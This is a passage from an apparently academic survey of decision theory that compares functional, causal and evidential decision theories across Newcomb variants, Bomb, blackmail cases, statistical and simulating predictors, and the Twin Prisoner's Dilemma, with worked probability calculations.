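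The example is weaker than the general point. Even if the foreign machine computes the negative of the sum, its display still depends on the sum, and a graph could show that with an arrow. The other process matters to a choice if it would have differed, whatever it is called. MacAskill's broader worry is that almost any complicated process computes almost any function under some interpretation. If part of the American economy happens to match F under a strange enough mapping, an agent that supposes a different output must also suppose a different economy. FDT needs a reason to exclude such mappings, and its defenders have not supplied one. Abram Demski, who works on related theories, replies that other decision theories have similar trouble with agents that are physical programs. He may be right, but FDT still needs a way to decide which arrows belong in the graph.

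MacAskill also objects that most predictors run nothing like the agent's algorithm. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor might ask only where people come from. Levinstein and Soares had already accepted that if a predictor looks only at eye colour, and 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, a blue-eyed follower of FDT takes both as well. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the theory's motivation, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. But Sjölander's calculation supports Levinstein and Soares, because taking one box just costs the agent $1,000 when the prediction does not depend on how the agent decides.

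A predictor who relies on the agent's past choices is harder to classify. Those choices were outputs of the same function for different inputs, so to decide whether the prediction depends on the present output, we have to answer Schwarz's question of what else changes when we suppose that output to be different.

MacAskill also objects that FDT makes tiny physical changes matter implausibly much. Suppose a gene causes both a tendency to take one box and, by a purely chemical route, the presence of the million. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that an agent reads the gene and fills the box accordingly, and that we gradually make this agent more sophisticated until it is a full predictor. At some point FDT switches to recommending one box.

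Any theory that maximises expected utility has switches of this kind. With the usual prizes, one-boxing becomes better when the agent's output changes the probability of the million by more than 0.001. Near that point the two acts are worth almost the same, so the switch matters little. The objection is serious only if dependence must be either absent or complete, since the value of one-boxing would then jump by hundreds of thousands of dollars. To avoid such a jump, FDT needs degrees of dependence between similar algorithms. Levinstein and Soares admit that they have no theory of that similarity.

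### Choosing a known harm

MacAskill's best-known case is Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note predicting that the agent will take the right box. FDT recommends taking the left box, even though the agent will burn to death.

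Agents who would go left even if they saw the bomb almost never see one, and they save $100. Before the prediction, this disposition is better unless avoiding the fire is worth more than $100 × 10²⁴. MacAskill objects that an agent certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the better one, and that any decision theory should respect this principle.

Demski replies that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge a decision rule by its expected utility over all the situations this process produces. MacAskill answers that earlier probabilities are a poor guide, because someone who once thought she probably preferred avocado sandwiches, but has since found that she prefers hummus, should eat hummus. Demski rightly points out that the best rule by her earlier probabilities is "eat whichever you turn out to prefer", so both views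 recommend hummus. They disagree in Bomb, where the best rule by earlier probabilities requires an act that is worse in the situation the agent knows it is in.

Another reply questions the set-up, arguing that updateless theories conflict with MacAskill only if the predictor showed the simulation a bomb. If the simulation saw no bomb, the best rule is to go left when there is no bomb and right when there is one, so updateless theories agree with him.

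Schwarz's cases have the same structure but less exotic predictors. In one, the victim can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and nobody will ever hear of it. Under FDT, the victim should refuse if the blackmailer is good enough at picking people who would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate how good for a demand of $1,000 and a threatened loss of $1,000,000. If someone who would refuse has probability e of being threatened, refusing costs $1,000,000e on average and paying costs $1,000, so refusing is better when e is below 0.001. Schwarz calls it insane to refuse once the threat has arrived, but admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He adds that one can build an agent that resists blackmail without FDT, by giving a CDT agent enough pride to prefer ruining the blackmailer.

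In Schwarz's other case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist. He prefers a miserable life to not existing, so FDT recommends having children. Among people who exist and face this choice, followers of CDT have better lives than followers of FDT. FDT looks better only if one also counts the people who would never have been born.

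All these verdicts come from ignoring an observation, so one might keep logical dependence but let the agent update, as MacDermott and colleagues do in their updateful FDT. It recommends taking the right-hand box in Bomb and paying the $1, and still recommends taking one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem. They say that it intuitively disagrees with EDT about XOR Blackmail, but their formula seems to agree with EDT. If the agent first sets the act to "pay" and then conditions on the letter, which depends on that output, termites again become impossible, and the agent pays. Ignoring the observation therefore leads the original FDT to take the box with the bomb, but also stops it from paying in XOR Blackmail.

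### Updateless EDT as a substitute

We can imagine every instance of an agent's source code compiling differently, but no known experiment would show what else would change. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest updateless EDT as a substitute. Updateless EDT also needs no separate account of copies, because evidence about how one agent decides is evidence about how similar agents decide.

The substitute works well in XOR Blackmail. Before the letter arrives, having a rule of paying is no evidence about termites, so the homeowner compares the same two rows as under FDT and refuses to pay. EDT goes wrong there by conditioning on the letter, and correcting that mistake does not require logical counterfactuals.

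The two theories give different recommendations when a rule is correlated with something that does not depend on it. For instance, if the predictor looks only at education, updateless EDT recommends taking one box and FDT recommends taking both. An agent that knows its own education could remove the correlation by conditioning on it, but it would then be updating on at least one observation. Updateless EDT also inherits the problem of probability zero, because an agent certain of its own rule cannot condition on having a different one.

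## How to specify a predictor without contradiction

FDT, updateless CDT and updateless EDT can disagree about how many boxes to take, depending on whether the predictor studied how the agent decides or only background facts, such as where the agent went to school. Calling the predictor "reliable" does not distinguish these cases. A complete specification includes what the predictor observes and when, whether it forecasts the agent's act or decision rule, and for which agents its accuracy R holds. Some combinations of these are impossible, and the simplest example arises when the agent can see the prediction.

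### Agents who see the prediction

Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the second box exactly when it forecasts that the agent will take only that box. The agent's rule determines which forecasts can come true.

| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Forecast "one box" is | Forecast "both boxes" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | right | wrong |
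| both boxes | both boxes | wrong | right |
| one box | both boxes | right | right |
| both boxes | one box | wrong | wrong |

The agent in the last row always does the opposite of the forecast, so no predictor can be accurate about it. As Neal notes, either forecast about the agent in the third row will be correct, so a perfect record requires no skill. That agent's winnings are also undetermined, since it gets $1,000,000 if the forecast is one-boxing and $1,000 if it is two-boxing.

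In a graph, the contradiction appears as a loop, because the prediction both influences the act and has to depend on it. Hiding the prediction removes the loop only if the agent cannot work it out. An agent with the predictor's source code and enough computing time could run the code and do the opposite of what it predicts. The specification therefore has to limit what the agent can calculate as well as what it can see.

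### Forecasting a response

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the loop by having the predictor forecast only how the agent would respond to a full box. The contrary agent in the last row would respond by taking both boxes, so an accurate predictor leaves the box empty. The agent then sees an empty box, takes it alone and gets nothing. The forecast is still correct because it covered only what the agent would do if the box were full.

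They conclude from this that, in general, an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule, which includes its response to a full box. We can then choose any probabilities for the prediction given the rule, and any for the act given what the agent sees, and the two will always be consistent.

Christopher Meacham instead kept the original predictor and banned agents from following rules that falsify its predictions. The ban removes the contradiction, but nothing in the story explains what would stop an agent from following such a rule. The ban also leaves the winnings in the third row undetermined. If the predictor forecasts the agent's response, the winnings are $1,000,000, because this agent would take one box on seeing the million.

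The change does make the accuracy claim harder to check, because when the predictor leaves the box empty, nobody finds out what the agent would have done with a full one. To test those forecasts, someone would have to fill some of the boxes the predictor would have left empty and observe what the agents choose.

### Coins the predictor cannot see

An agent can also defeat a predictor without knowing anything about the forecast. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to decide, and the predictor, who cannot foresee the toss, forecasts "one box" with probability s. The forecast is right with probability 0.5s + 0.5(1 − s), which is 0.5 whatever s is. If the agent instead takes one box with probability p, the best possible forecast is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Someone who claims an accuracy of 0.99 for every agent therefore assumes that nobody randomises with a p between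 0.01 and 0.99.

Predicting rules also helps here, up to a point. MacDermott and colleagues treat a random choice as a fixed response to a random observation, such as "one box if heads". A predictor could know this rule perfectly and still be wrong about the act half the time, so we also have to specify what such a predictor does with the money.

Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty if it predicts that the agent will randomise, so an agent who tosses a fair coin wins $500 on average. Neal thinks this restriction is unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty whenever the agent's reasoning involves logarithms. In a version that Neal credits to Scott Aaronson, the predictor fills the box with the same probability p with which the agent will take one box. The average payoff is then $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p), or $500,500 for a fair coin. EDT recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p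 = 0, so the two theories still disagree. But if we read a full box as a forecast of one-boxing and an empty box as a forecast of two-boxing, the forecast is right with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is still one half for a fair coin.

### One game or two

Wolpert and Benford's objection applies even if the agent sees nothing and tosses no coins. They argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing incompatible games, because only the two-boxer's game lets the agent choose independently of the forecast.

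Simple algebra shows that nobody can play both games at once. Let g be the probability that the predictor forecasts "one box". If choice and forecast are independent, the forecast is right with probability g for one-boxers and 1 − g for two-boxers. These sum to 1, so they cannot both be above one half. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the predictor's exact accuracy is irrelevant, since the games conflict at almost any level of accuracy. The order of events is also irrelevant, they add, because the analysis is the same if the algorithm makes its "prediction" after the choice. An agent who could choose between the games against a perfect predictor should pick the two-boxer's game only if the probability that the million is already in the box is above 0.999.

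They are right that the two games are incompatible, but the forecast's accuracy still affects what an agent should do. If the forecast is right with probability R₁ for one-boxers and R₂ for two-boxers, EDT favours taking one box when R₁ + R₂ is greater than 1.001. In the story, the choice does not cause the forecast, but nothing makes the two independent. As Neal replies, they can still be correlated.

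Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, also considers the problem incoherent, but attributes this to hidden self-reference. A common cause of the prediction and the choice would have to be an earlier state of the agent's brain, and Slezak argues that the only relevant state is the decision itself, which comes too late for the predictor to examine. On this view, the agent is playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against itself, because the predictor only reflects the agent's own choice, and there is no right choice. The argument has some force against an infallible predictor, and the self-reference is real when an agent sees or computes the forecast. But a predictor who only needs to beat chance can use any earlier fact that makes one choice more likely than the other.

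### What the chooser is allowed to know

Neal sets out thirteen conditions for a valid Newcomb problem. Many make the usual assumptions explicit: the predictor examines human participants before they deliberate, they then have ample time to think, they care only about money, and they play once. The population must include some people who take one box and some who take both, because if everyone were perfectly rational, they would all choose alike and prediction would be trivial.

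The most demanding condition concerns what the participant knows. Let B be everything the participant knows while deliberating, including private thoughts and memories. Then

P(forecast right | one box, B) = P(forecast right | both boxes, B) = R.

Without this condition, a participant has no reason to use the predictor's published record as a credence. Neal illustrates this with a game show that Viger, Hefer and Viger invented to mock two-boxers. The oracle, Cassandra, is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. The contestant's classmates have just scoffed at someone for taking one box, so she can infer before choosing that her own box is empty. EDT then also recommends taking both boxes.

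If a philosophy student were new to the subject and had not heard her classmates' opinions, her own choice could still be evidence about what philosophy students do, and so about Cassandra's forecast. But if she had been a military intelligence officer, she might doubt that Cassandra's record applied to people like her.

Randomising also violates the condition. Suppose half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart is right 80% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 knows that the forecast was "one box", which will be right if the participant takes one box and wrong otherwise. For such cases, Neal considers a weaker condition, which requires only that the overall probability of a correct forecast stay at R. This example meets it, since 0.8 × 1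 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

### A predictor built from statistics

To show that a problem of this kind could really happen, Neal describes a predictor who uses only group statistics. His first example has two groups, which would look like this in a population of 1,000.

| | Would take one box | Would take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group (800 people) | 40 | 760 |
| Smaller group (200 people) | 110 | 90 |

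The obvious method is to forecast whatever most of a person's group would do. This correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73.3%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89.4%). To make the accuracies equal, the predictor has to randomise. If it forecasts "one box" for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one, it correctly predicts 77.0% of one-boxers and 77.0% of two-boxers, the highest equal accuracy these groups allow. In another example, groups containing 20%, 30% and 50% of the population take one box at rates of 80%, 10% and 70%, and the maximum is 70.7%. Both maximums are far above the 50.05% accuracy at which EDT and CDT begin to disagree.

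Collecting the statistics would require deceit, because people may not act as they say they would. The predictor must convince a sample of people that they face a real predictor with, say, R = 0.7, and record their choices. If those choices allow an accuracy of only 0.65, the predictor tries again with new people and a lower claim, until the claim matches the achievable accuracy. Neal admits that the process could end at 0.5, but thinks this unlikely.

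A 1992 experiment by Shafir and Tversky gives some support. They told 40 people that a program had analysed their answers to earlier questions and predicted their choice in a small Newcomb problem. No such program existed, and 65% of the participants took one box. Afterwards, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule that, applied to the earlier answers, would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. As Neal says, these figures probably overstate how accurate the rule would be for new people, since it was chosen to fit the same 40.

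The two-group example also answers Wolpert and Benford by showing that independence and predictive skill can coexist in a single distribution. Within each group, choice and forecast are independent. Whatever they take, everyone in the smaller group finds the million, and everyone in the larger group has a 13.9% chance of finding it. Across the whole population, choice and forecast are correlated because one-boxers are more likely than two-boxers to belong to the smaller group.

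A participant who knew their group and the predictor's method would therefore have no evidential reason to take one box. Neal's condition holds if participants do not know their group, which is plausible if the groups depend on brain volume or gene variants. It can also hold if they know their group but not how its members tend to choose, because their own choice is then evidence of how the others choose.

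Neal calculated what such participants should believe when R is 0.7. With two equally large groups and no other relevant information, they should give the forecast a 0.7 probability of being correct. If the groups contain 80% and 20% of the population, the probability is 0.717 for members of the larger group and 0.631 for members of the smaller one. Private information can lower it further, in one calculation to 0.562 for people with a trait that only a fifth of the population shares.

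These cases violate the condition as stated, but EDT and CDT still disagree in them. In the most lopsided case Neal reports, a participant should assign probability 0.769 to the forecast being right after taking one box and 0.287 after taking both. These probabilities sum to 1.056, so EDT still favours taking one box, whose expected payoff is $769,000, against $714,000 for taking both. The disagreement disappears only when participants know enough that their own choice is almost irrelevant to the forecast.

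### Why Neal takes both boxes here

Neal thinks it is rational to take both boxes when the predictor is statistical. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading. The predictor may be using church membership, library records or bowling scores. Under any particular explanation of how these facts link the choice to the forecast, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Neal sees no reason for the answer to change if the chooser doesn't know which explanation is true.

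John Pollock made a similar argument about a predictor who looks at a single gene. Participants can take a test that reveals which variant they have, and therefore what is in the box. Pollock assumes that everyone would take both boxes after seeing either result, and infers that they should also do so without the test. Suppose the two variants are equally common and people's choices match their gene 90% of the time. For an undecided follower of EDT, one-boxing untested is worth $900,000, while taking the test and then both boxes is worth $501,000, so they would refuse even a free test. Ahmed replies that choosing with and without the test are different problems, because the choice is evidence about the gene only before the test. That makes EDT consistent, but its follower would still pay to avoid the test.

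Neal's "impersonal Newcomb problem" removes the individual forecast altogether. Let q be the proportion of a population who would take one box. The predictor fills everyone's box if q is above one half and nobody's if it is below. Participants know only that q is either R or 1 − R, and start out thinking these equally likely. A participant who takes one box and considers themselves typical should conclude that

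P(q = R | one box) = 0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R.

The same holds for taking both boxes, so the condition on the participant's knowledge is satisfied. If R is 0.8, EDT values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. Yet the forecast is right about everyone who makes the majority choice and wrong about everyone else.

| | One-boxers win | Two-boxers win |
|---|---|---|
| 80% would take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
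| 20% would take one box | $0 | $1,000 |

In either population, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so they can't be criticised for ending up poorer. This is a good case for CDT because it shows that one-boxing costs money. A defender of EDT can respond by combining many populations of both kinds. Four fifths of all one-boxers would then come from rich populations, and one-boxers would average $800,000 against $201,000 for two-boxers. But taking one box does not move a participant to a richer population, and this is easier to see here than when the forecast is about a single person.

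### Agents who cannot settle on a choice

Some problems make an agent unpredictable just by how they interact with its decision theory. In Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance" problem, the opaque box contains $100 or nothing, and the other box is empty. After choosing, but before opening anything, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. The predictor's accuracy is above 0.75, so betting on "right" makes money on average.

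Suppose a follower of CDT plans both steps together. Two plans remain once the agent discards the dominated ones. Taking one box and betting on "wrong" yields $75 whatever the forecast was. Taking both boxes and betting on "wrong" yields $175 if the forecast was "one box" and loses $25 if it was "both boxes". Taking both boxes is therefore better if the agent's credence in a "one box" forecast is above one half. But leaning towards both boxes lowers that credence, which makes taking one box look better.

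Neal gives this agent a button that switches its choice and a timer that runs out at an unknown moment. The agent presses the button repeatedly, so its final choice depends on the exact timing. Its credence that the forecast was "one box" stays close to one half. If the forecast and the final choice are independent, the forecast is right half the time, which contradicts the stated accuracy. Neal concludes that making the problem possible would require at least simulating the participant's thoughts, and that forbidding randomisation here amounts to forbidding CDT.

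He suggests that the same may be true of other problems raised against CDT, including Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer. This is less convincing because the seller in that problem may not need to be very accurate. With a $3 prize, she must predict correctly more than two thirds of the time to profit, but with a prize just above $2, she only needs to do slightly better than chance. Real people pressing a button would probably be predictable enough for that.

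### A predictor who runs a copy

Statistics about groups will not produce an accuracy of 0.9999, because a person's choice may depend on whether an old memory surfaces or a pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal therefore argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail, as well as the room they are in. Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) calls the prediction task "you-complete", meaning that a predictor who could do it reliably would in effect possess another copy of you.

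Nobody knows whether such a simulation of a human being is possible. A quantum state cannot be copied exactly, so the answer depends on whether thought involves only coarser features of the brain. A program on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to copy, but Neal treats that as a different problem, where it is unclear even whether two identical runs create two minds.

Functionalists hold that whether a system has a mind depends on how it works, whatever it is made of. If they are right, the simulation is conscious, and nothing in its thoughts reveals that it is a simulation. Neal had already concluded in an earlier paper, *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), that a participant facing such a predictor cannot know that they are not the simulation.

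This changes what CDT recommends. For the real participant, taking one box loses $1,000. For the simulation, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the real box. If the chooser thinks each equally likely, the causal advantage of one box is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

EDT recommends one box too, so Neal concludes that highly accurate predictors provide no evidence against CDT. The argument does not need the chooser to think they are equally likely to be the simulation or the original. If c is their credence that they are the simulation, one box is better when 1,000,000c > 1,000(1 − c), or c > 1/1,001. Even someone with serious doubts about functionalism could easily have a credence that high.

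But participants in Newcomb's problem normally know that the boxes are already full or empty, and this chooser does not. Neal acknowledges that one could disqualify the case for this reason, and says that a problem with a near-perfect predictor would then be impossible. Either way, CDT recommends taking one box here because the choice may causally determine what goes into the box, so its answer to the original problem has not changed.

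### Whose money the simulation wants

The calculation also assumes that the simulated chooser wants the real participant to be rich. The simulation will never spend the money, and the predictor will probably switch it off soon after it chooses. If it cares only about its own future, it gains nothing from either choice. A chooser with such preferences should therefore decide as if they were the real participant, and CDT again recommends both boxes.

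Neal finds such indifference bizarre, since the simulation has nearly the same thoughts as the real participant and cannot be sure it is not the real one. He also doubts that the indifference is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about their exact present self would have no reason to care about their own future.

A simulation needs to care only slightly about the real participant for taking one box to be the better choice. Suppose the chooser, if simulated, would value each of the real participant's dollars at a fraction k of what it would be worth to them as the real participant. If the chooser is equally likely to be either, taking one box is better when k is above 0.001. Almost any actual person would care that much about a near-duplicate. However, Neal stipulates that participants care only about the money they obtain, not what other participants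 receive, so k is zero if the simulation counts as a separate participant. The argument therefore has to treat the two as one person when considering who cares about the money, but as two when considering whose choice causes what.

### Predictors who simulate only sometimes

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) tests how far this reasoning extends. Its standard is the policy with the highest evidential expected value before the agent enters the problem. In one example, a predictor tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulation takes one box, and on heads it fills the box at random. The predictor is right 75% of the time, so before the problem begins, the expected value of a policy of taking one box is $750,000, compared with $251,000 for taking both.

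To apply CDT, the agent needs a credence that it is the simulation. Choosing this credence resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once or twice depending on a coin toss, without letting her remember an earlier waking. "Halfers" keep a credence of one half in each result of the toss, while "thirders" give more credence to the result that produces more wakings.

| | Halfer's credence | Thirder's credence |
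|---|---|---|
| Heads, and I am real | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and I am real | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and I am the simulation | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| CDT's margin for one box | $249,250 | $332,667 |

The halfer and thirder views both favour one box here, but they give different recommendations when simulation is rare. Suppose the predictor simulates with probability 0.0015 and otherwise fills the box at random. Judged in advance, one-boxing is still better by $500 on average. The halfer's credence in being the simulation is 0.00075, so one-boxing has an expected gain of $750 and an expected loss of about $999, and CDT recommends both boxes. The thirder's credence is about twice as large, so CDT recommends one. This fits Piccione and Rubinstein's general result that, when all the dependence comes from exact copies, the policy that looks best in advance is always among those that CDT allows a thirder.

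Many predictors run no simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might still identify with the prediction, reasoning that anything certain to act as the agent does should be treated like an exact copy. This is much harder to accept than Neal's premise. A statistician's forecast on a card does not deliberate, and a person reading the instructions in front of two boxes can be sure that they are not the card. For such predictors, we can calculate credences that would make CDT agree with the best policy, but the agent has little reason to adopt them.

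### Several simulations

If simulations are unreliable, a predictor might run three and go with the majority. Neal shows that the best policy is then slightly random. Suppose the real participant and each simulation independently take one box with probability p. At least two of the three simulations do so with probability q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³, and the real participant's average payoff is

$1,000,000q + $1,000(1 − p).

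With a single simulation, q would equal p, and p = 1 would be best. With three, one simulation that takes both boxes doesn't change the prediction, because the other two outvote it, while a real participant who takes both gains $1,000. Occasionally taking both boxes therefore raises the average payoff, as long as it is rare enough that two simulations hardly ever do so together. The best p is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. This raises the average payoff by only eight cents, to $1,000,000.08. If the smaller prize were $100,000, the best policy would be to take both about once in 59 times, for an average gain of roughly $843.

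CDT can endorse the same policy from the inside. The chooser is real with probability 1/4 and a simulation with probability 3/4. A simulation's choice affects the majority only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). With the usual prizes, the causal advantage of one box is therefore

−$250 + $1,500,000 × p(1 − p).

This is zero at the best p. The chooser prefers taking both boxes when it considers a slightly higher p and taking one box when it considers a slightly lower p, so the policy is stable.

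The advantage is also zero when p is about 0.00017, and below that it is negative. A chooser who is almost certain that every version of itself will take both boxes expects the other two simulations to settle the majority whatever it does. Under CDT it then takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Neal discusses only the better solution. In the insurance problem he favours choosing the stable policy with the highest expected utility. That rule would select near-certain one-boxing here too, but it is an addition to CDT. So when there is one simulation, the possibility of being it is enough to lead a CDT chooser to one-box, but when there are three, the choice also depends on what the chooser expects the others to do.

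Cooper and colleagues' general results have the same limitation, since they prove that CDT allows the best policies, but not that it excludes worse ones. The results also require the probability of each forecast to vary smoothly, or at least continuously, with the agent's probabilities of choosing each act. Nozick's predictor, who leaves the box empty if the agent randomises at all, does not meet this requirement, and neither does one who forecasts whichever act is more likely. A fixed number of simulations cannot reproduce these jumps in probability, and Cooper and colleagues show that in some problems with jumps, no reasonable view about which copy one might be reconciles CDT with the best policy.

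## How to specify correlation with copies and imitators

A predictor uses its simulation of an agent only to decide how to fill a box. In other problems, the copy is a player with its own choice and payoff. Mimetic correlation, meaning correlation with copies, twins and imitators, then has to make sense from each player's point of view, because each considers what its own choice indicates about the other's.

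The standard example is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. The table lists the chooser's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the version that MacDermott and colleagues use, the chooser can see that the opponent has identical source code. The chooser knows that this code will compile into the same decision rule for both players, but can find out what that rule does only by deciding.

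### Imitators, twins and strangers

"The other player is like you" can describe at least three different situations.

An imitator watches the first player's choice and then repeats it. The choice causes the imitation, so EDT and CDT both recommend that the first player cooperate, which yields a payoff of 1 instead of 0. By contrast, someone who moves second and is free to choose already knows what the first player did, so their own act is no longer evidence about it, and both theories recommend defecting. Real people seem to respond to this difference. Daley and Sadowski report in *Magical thinking* (2017) that Shafir and Tversky found that people who moved second cooperated less often than people who moved simultaneously, even when the first player had cooperated.

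Twins run from the same source, so their choices match because of a common cause, and neither influences the other. Leslie (1991) discusses a universe with two exactly matching halves, where someone who wants a bird killed in the other half need only throw a stone the right way in this one. Leslie says that the thrower "quasi-causes" the double's throw, which he grants is not true causation but thinks is just as good for getting things done. A causal decision theorist will reply that the double's throw does not depend causally on the thrower's, however reliably the two match.

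Strangers may merely resemble each other. Suppose that either 90% or 10% of people cooperate in this game, and that a player considers these equally likely. Her own cooperation is then evidence that cooperation is common. The arithmetic is the same as for the coin of unknown bias: the probability that the other player cooperates is 0.82 if she cooperates and 0.18 if she defects. So

V(cooperate) = −1 + 2 × 0.82 = 0.64

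V(defect) = 2 × 0.18 = 0.36

and EDT recommends cooperating. If the two possible proportions are 80% and 20%, the probabilities are 0.68 and 0.32, the two values swap places, and EDT recommends defecting. The correlation disappears altogether if she learns the true proportion. CDT recommends defecting throughout.

### Two graphs for the twins

MacDermott and colleagues draw two graphs for twins with the same code, because "changing the agent's decision rule" can mean two things. It can mean changing the physical result of compiling the code in one machine, which doesn't affect the twin's machine, or changing how the code compiles on every machine. In both graphs, the twins' acts together determine the payoff.

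- Physical graph: my act ← my rule ← source code → twin's rule → twin's act.
- Logical graph: my act ← my rule → twin's rule → twin's act.

In either graph, my act and my rule are evidence about the twin's act, so EDT and updateless EDT recommend cooperating. CDT cuts the arrow into my act, and updateless CDT cuts the arrow from the source code to my rule. Under both theories, my choice then has no effect on the twin's act, so both recommend defecting. FDT intervenes on my rule in the logical graph, where the twin's act changes with mine, so it recommends cooperating.

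My twin is entitled to draw the same logical graph with the arrow between our rules reversed, and a single graph with both arrows has a loop. MacDermott and colleagues mention mutual causation between the rules as an alternative, but choose to model the world from one agent's point of view. Yudkowsky's single logical node for a shared calculation avoids the problem, because both twins can use the same graph. But it suits only players who run the same calculation, and most pairs of players don't match perfectly.

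### A graded case

Suppose that the other player mirrors my choice with probability α, and otherwise cooperates with probability p regardless of what I do. The probability that the other cooperates is then α + (1 − α)p if I cooperate and (1 − α)p if I defect. So

V(cooperate) = −1 + 2 × [α + (1 − α)p]

V(defect) = 2 × (1 − α)p

Subtracting cancels the terms containing p and leaves V(cooperate) − V(defect) = 2α − 1. EDT therefore recommends cooperating when α is above 1/2, however likely the other player otherwise is to cooperate. If cooperating lowers your own payoff by c and raises the other player's by g, the condition is α > c/g.

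CDT's answer depends on what produces the mirroring. If α is the probability that an imitator will see my choice and copy it, CDT uses the same calculation and threshold. If α is the probability that a twin or a stranger will match my choice, defecting is better by 1 under CDT for every α, including α = 1. To apply FDT, we also need to know how much of the matching comes from shared reasoning and how much from shared habits or upbringing. So stating the probability of matching doesn't fully specify the problem, just as stating a predictor's accuracy doesn't.

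### Is the other player a predictor?

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In his version, each of two prisoners may take a transparent box containing $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves his $1,000 behind. Lewis derives this game from Newcomb's problem by removing inessential details. Nobody has to predict a prisoner's choice, as long as his million depends on some process that could be used to predict it, such as running a replica of him. The most readily available replica is the other prisoner, who is in the same predicament.

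EDT can recommend leaving the thousand even when the replica is a poor one. Let r be the ratio of the small prize to the large one, and let p be the average of the probability of a match given that I take the thousand and the probability of a match given that I leave it. EDT recommends leaving the thousand when p exceeds (1 + r)/2, which is 0.5005 with these prizes. In the graded case p is (1 + α)/2, so Lewis's condition is α > r. With a cost of 1 and a gift of 2, r is 1/2, and the players need to match more than 75% of the time on average for EDT to recommend cooperating. Below the threshold, EDT and CDT both recommend defecting. Lewis himself would take the thousand however alike the prisoners were.

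Neal argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma is closer to the impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the forecast concerns a whole population, and that players who care only about their own payoffs should defect. The example of the strangers shows why this view is appealing. If 90% of people cooperate, cooperators average 0.8 and defectors 1.8; if 10% cooperate, the averages are −0.8 and 0.2. Defectors average 1 more in either population, and cooperating does not move a player into the more cooperative one.

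This comparison fits twins less well, because their match doesn't depend on what most people do. Neal's simulation argument, which led CDT to recommend one box, doesn't apply to them either. A chooser who might be the simulation could fill the real participant's box by taking one box. But both twins are real and have their own payoffs, and whichever twin the chooser is, it gains 1 by defecting and the other loses 2. Under CDT it should cooperate only if it values the twin's gains more than half as much as its own. But then cooperating is better whatever the twin does, and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

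### Can both players hold the same belief?

Unlike a predictor, the other prisoner has to decide what their own choice indicates about the agent. If the graded case is to describe the world, and not just one player's opinion of it, both players' beliefs should come from one joint distribution over the four outcomes.

Call the players Ann and Ben, and let their overall probabilities of cooperating be x and y. If their choices were independent, they would both cooperate with probability xy. Let k be the amount by which the true probability exceeds this. Then

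P(Ben cooperates | Ann cooperates) − P(Ben cooperates | Ann defects) = k / [x(1 − x)]

P(Ann cooperates | Ben cooperates) − P(Ann cooperates | Ben defects) = k / [y(1 − y)]

In the graded case each difference equals the chooser's α. If Ann and Ben have the same α, strictly between 0 and 1, then x(1 − x) = y(1 − y). This rearranges to (x − y)(1 − x − y) = 0, so their cooperation rates must either be equal or sum to one.

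The following distribution shows what happens otherwise.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ann defects | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Ben cooperates with probability 1 if Ann does and 0.8 if she doesn't, so Ann's α is 0.2. Ann cooperates with probability 0.56 if Ben does and never if he doesn't, so Ben's α is 0.56. According to EDT, Ann should defect and Ben should cooperate, even though neither holds a false belief.

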